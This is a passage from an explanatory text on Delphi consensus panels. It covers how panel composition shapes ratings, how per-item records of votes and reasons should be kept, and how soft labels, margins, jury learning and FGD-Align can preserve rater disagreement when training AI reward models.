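Most of these comparisons involve only one or two panels. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) asked 346 people in 20 groups to rate 64 scenarios on a nine-point scale. The scenarios concerned psychological treatments and antidepressants for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel syndrome and back pain. Some groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), while others also included mental health professionals, many of them from a register of behavioural and cognitive psychotherapists or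 a section for hospital psychiatrists.

Profession made the largest difference. For chronic fatigue, mental health professionals scored cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than GPs did, while GPs scored antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Between rounds, participants typically moved about a third of the way toward their group's median. But mental health professionals moved slightly further in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did, so I roughly calculate that the second round narrowed the gap only from 1.2 points to about 1.0.

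The materials and the question also affected the scores. Groups that received a literature review moved about 0.16 points further in favour of treatment than groups that did not. When the researchers told participants to assume ideal resources instead of realistic ones, women gave higher scores but men did not. These effects are small, but they could decide a five-to-four vote. Only 7 to 9 percent of those invited took part, so a record should include the number of refusals as well as the professions represented.

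### Who is missing

Even if the nine clinicians in the example all belonged to different professions, the panel could still leave out the people who send such messages. Avery, Chalmers and colleagues (2015), in *The importance of stakeholder selection in core outcome set development*, collected answers from 115 patients, 17 nurses and 52 doctors about which outcomes clinical trials should always measure.

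| Outcomes rated essential | Patients | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 items | 53 | 47 | 26 |
| Outcomes that patients report themselves | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| Harmful side effects | All | 12 | 15 |

The three groups also ranked the outcomes differently, which suggests that patients weren't simply more generous with the word "essential". The patients' top three were all benefits of treatment, while the doctors' top three included two side effects. Nurses weren't a reliable substitute for patients either, since they rated fewer than half of the side effects essential. A developer who expects helpline volunteers to speak for users should check whether they do.

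A panel also can't vote for a criterion that nobody proposed. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* describes a review in which patients helped with the design and pointed to important outcomes that none of the trials had measured.

The gap between professionals and patients is sometimes small. The panels in *Agreeing the content of a patient‐reported outcome measure for primary care* largely agreed on which outcomes to include. The researchers suggest that patients and clinicians differ more over how care is delivered than over its outcomes. That explanation is doubtful, because Avery and colleagues also asked about outcomes and found large differences.

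Professionals may change their views if they see what patients think. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, ran a Delphi on surgery for oesophageal cancer and randomly varied the feedback. Professionals who saw both patients' and colleagues' ratings rated 21 items important, compared with 16 for those who saw only colleagues' ratings. To count as important, an item needed a score of 7 or higher from more than 70 percent of participants. The average scores differed only slightly, so much of the difference probably came from items near that threshold.

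Putting users and professionals in one panel could hide some of what users think. Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives*, ran one panel of professionals, one of pregnant women and new mothers, and one that mixed the two. Participants changed 55 percent of their ratings after an anonymous online discussion. The researchers suggest that patients are more likely to change their ratings in mixed panels, and professionals more likely to do so among themselves. With only one panel of each kind, this is a hypothesis, as they acknowledge. If it is right, a developer who adds two users to a panel of clinicians may record less of what users think than one who lets users vote separately and then shows each group the other's results.

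### A record for each item

ACCORD, the 2024 reporting guideline for consensus methods in health research, is a good starting point for deciding what to keep. Logullo and colleagues ask researchers to name their method in the title, explain why they needed a consensus, and describe the materials, people, money and procedures behind it. They also ask researchers to specify any changes they made to a Delphi and to discuss possible biases. They stress that ACCORD is not a tool for judging quality, so a complete report can still describe a badly run panel.

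ACCORD covers the reporting of a whole consensus exercise, usually in one article. AI developers also need an entry for each item, because votes and reasons differ between items and someone may later train a model on the items separately. The entry for the nine clinicians could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The man's message, both replies, the model versions that wrote them, and any hidden instructions to the chatbot |
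| Question and materials | The exact question, the rubric version, the evidence and feedback shown, and the moderator's notes |
| Panel | Professions, numbers invited and refusing, conflicts of interest, and groups with no member |
| Ratings | Every panellist's vote in each round, under a code number |
| Reasons | Each panellist's reasons, with any that changed a vote marked |
| Threshold | 70 percent, fixed before the first round |
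| Panel result | "No consensus", five to four |
| Dissent from the majority | Four votes for B, with reasons |
| Training label | "A", by simple majority, with the name of whoever chose that rule |

Unlike a medical panel's report, a record of AI feedback needs to include the hidden instructions, the model versions and the training label. The training label matters most, because recording it separately from the panel's result lets a developer train on "A" without claiming that the panel agreed on it.

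The result field also needs a code for items that nobody can judge. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish as toxic or not. For each language, three of the researchers labelled the clips separately. They all agreed on 66 percent, split two to one on 32 percent and gave three different answers on 2 percent. Each then privately reviewed the majority labels and flagged any they disputed. The group discussed the flagged clips and those with no majority, which together made up 7 percent of the total.

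After the discussions, 40 clips had the label "Cannot say", meaning the raters agreed that nobody could tell, for example because the answer depended on who was speaking. Another eight had the label "No consensus", meaning the raters still disagreed. More context might settle the 40 clips, especially since the recordings were only two to eight seconds long, but the other eight may need someone to decide. The labels were also useful for testing, because two of the four toxicity detectors in the study marked some of these 48 clips as toxic and the other two marked none.

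The final labels still hide most of the initial disagreement. Raters first disagreed on about 660 clips, and more than 600 of those ended up with an ordinary "yes" or "no". Only the first-round ratings show which clips those were.

Keeping individual votes creates a privacy problem. If the panel has only one psychiatrist, a vote listed under "psychiatrist" identifies that person, and panellists who know this may be less willing to dissent. The organiser can keep the list matching code numbers to names private, publish professions only for groups of several people, and tell panellists before the first round what others will see.

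### Training on the disagreement

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) use "weak perspectivism" for collecting several opinions and then reducing them to one label, and "strong perspectivism" for keeping all the opinions throughout training and testing. A panel whose discussion ends in a single label practices weak perspectivism, however well it is run.

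The simplest way to keep the votes is to enter the pair nine times, with five copies labelled "A" and four labelled "B". But this gives the pair nine times the weight of one that a single person rated. Entering the pair once with a soft label of 5/9 for "A" avoids that. Both methods give the same best-fitting reward difference, 0.22. Basile and colleagues cite several studies in which models made better predictions when trained on labels that hadn't been combined into one, including work on medical images where models learned each rater's labels as well as the majority's. Those studies tested classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

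**Smaller margins.** Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, required a wider gap in reward when people would agree and a narrower one when they would not. With n votes, the margin is

m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

and the loss becomes −log σ(d − m), where d is now the preferred response's lead. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1 and a five-to-four vote gives 0.11. When the two rewards are equal, the unanimous pair pushes the model about 1.4 times as hard as the disputed one. However, this loss keeps falling as d grows, whatever the margin. Even an evenly split pair, with a margin of 0, just has the ordinary loss, so the method doesn't give disputed pairs a target the way a soft label does.

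Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimated preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on questions with one correct answer. By dataset, the change ranged from a gain of 0.19 to a loss of 0.04, though much of that variation could be chance because each dataset had only 25 pairs. A language model simulated ten votes for each training pair, and for the test, three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each response, so neither stage used votes from an actual group of people.

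**Jury learning**, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict how each individual rater would label an item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six people who have used a crisis line and three clinicians, and the system predicts each juror's vote and combines them. The developer has to choose the jury's composition explicitly and can change it without collecting new ratings. The method needs many ratings from each person, so it suits large groups of crowd workers better than a panel that judged 25 items. The votes are also predictions, and a real person who has used a crisis line might disagree with the vote predicted for them.

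Pan, Yu and colleagues describe **FGD-Align**, a 2026 method, as a way to preserve minority preferences. It calculates a soft label in four steps.

1. Each rater's judgment becomes three numbers that express its vagueness. "A is slightly better", for example, becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and "B is clearly better" becomes 0, 0.1 and 0.2.
2. For each criterion, such as helpfulness, the program finds the centre of the group's opinion, ranks raters by how close they are to it, and takes a weighted average.
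3. The program combines the criteria, giving more weight to those with higher kappas.
4. The result becomes the target for a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The second step seems to work against the stated aim. Suppose three of four raters say A is slightly better and one says B is clearly better. On the usual reading of the weighting formula, and with the published settings, the dissenter gets about 7 percent of the weight instead of 25. The target is then about 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a plain average. The third step also reduces the influence of the criteria raters dispute most.

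Pan and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model and tested it on 200 agreed and 200 disputed pairs from MultiPref.

| Model | Accuracy on agreed pairs | Closeness to 50–50 on disputed pairs | Separation of disputed from agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO on majority labels | 0.795 | 0.900 | 0.751 |
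| SimPO (a variant of DPO) on majority labels | 0.895 | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.812 |

FGD-Align beat SimPO by one item on agreed pairs. FGD-Align's score for closeness to 50–50 is almost the same as the starting model's, so the training preserved existing uncertainty. That is still an achievement, since SimPO lost most of it. But the measure would give a perfect 1 to a model that answered 50–50 to everything, and it scores a three-to-one split as if it should be even.

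The last column is better evidence. It gives the probability that the model is less certain about a randomly chosen disputed pair than about a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. FGD-Align raised this probability from 0.73 to 0.81, which is encouraging because Zhang and colleagues' reward models did not properly separate the two kinds of pair.

### Errors, and the need for one reply

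Some votes are mistakes, and a soft label preserves those too. In the lithium example, four of five panellists at first accepted the dangerous reply, so a soft label from that round would train the model to treat it as 80 percent acceptable. For a factual dispute, the developer should use the votes cast after someone has checked the facts. If the dispute is over standards, the first-round votes may be better, because later ones may reflect conformity. The developer can tell which kind of dispute it was only if the record includes the panellists' reasons.

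A soft label from a small panel also looks more precise than it is. If the nine clinicians were a random sample of all clinicians, five votes out of nine would be compatible with anything from about 27 to 81 percent support for A. The figure of 0.22 is therefore a poor estimate for the profession, even though it describes this panel well.

The chatbot must also send the man one reply. Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. The policy that maximises J(π) multiplies the original model's odds of A over B by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With d = ln(5/4), that factor is (5/4)^(1/β). If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, the trained model gives A five times in nine, matching the panel. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 9.3 and the model gives A about 90 percent of the time. Developers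 usually choose β to keep training stable, but it also determines how often users see the reply the minority preferred.

Matching the panel's split isn't obviously right either, because two men who sent the same message would get different replies by chance. The developer needs to choose a rule, such as following the majority or picking the reply that the fewest panellists find unacceptable. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't resolve how to represent minority views fairly, and soft labels don't resolve it either.

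Sometimes the panelists' reasons suggest a reply they were not offered. Suppose the four who preferred B wanted the man to have a number to call, and the five who preferred A wanted someone to ask whether he was in danger. The developer could write a third reply that asks the question and gives a number that works in his country, then have the panel vote on it.
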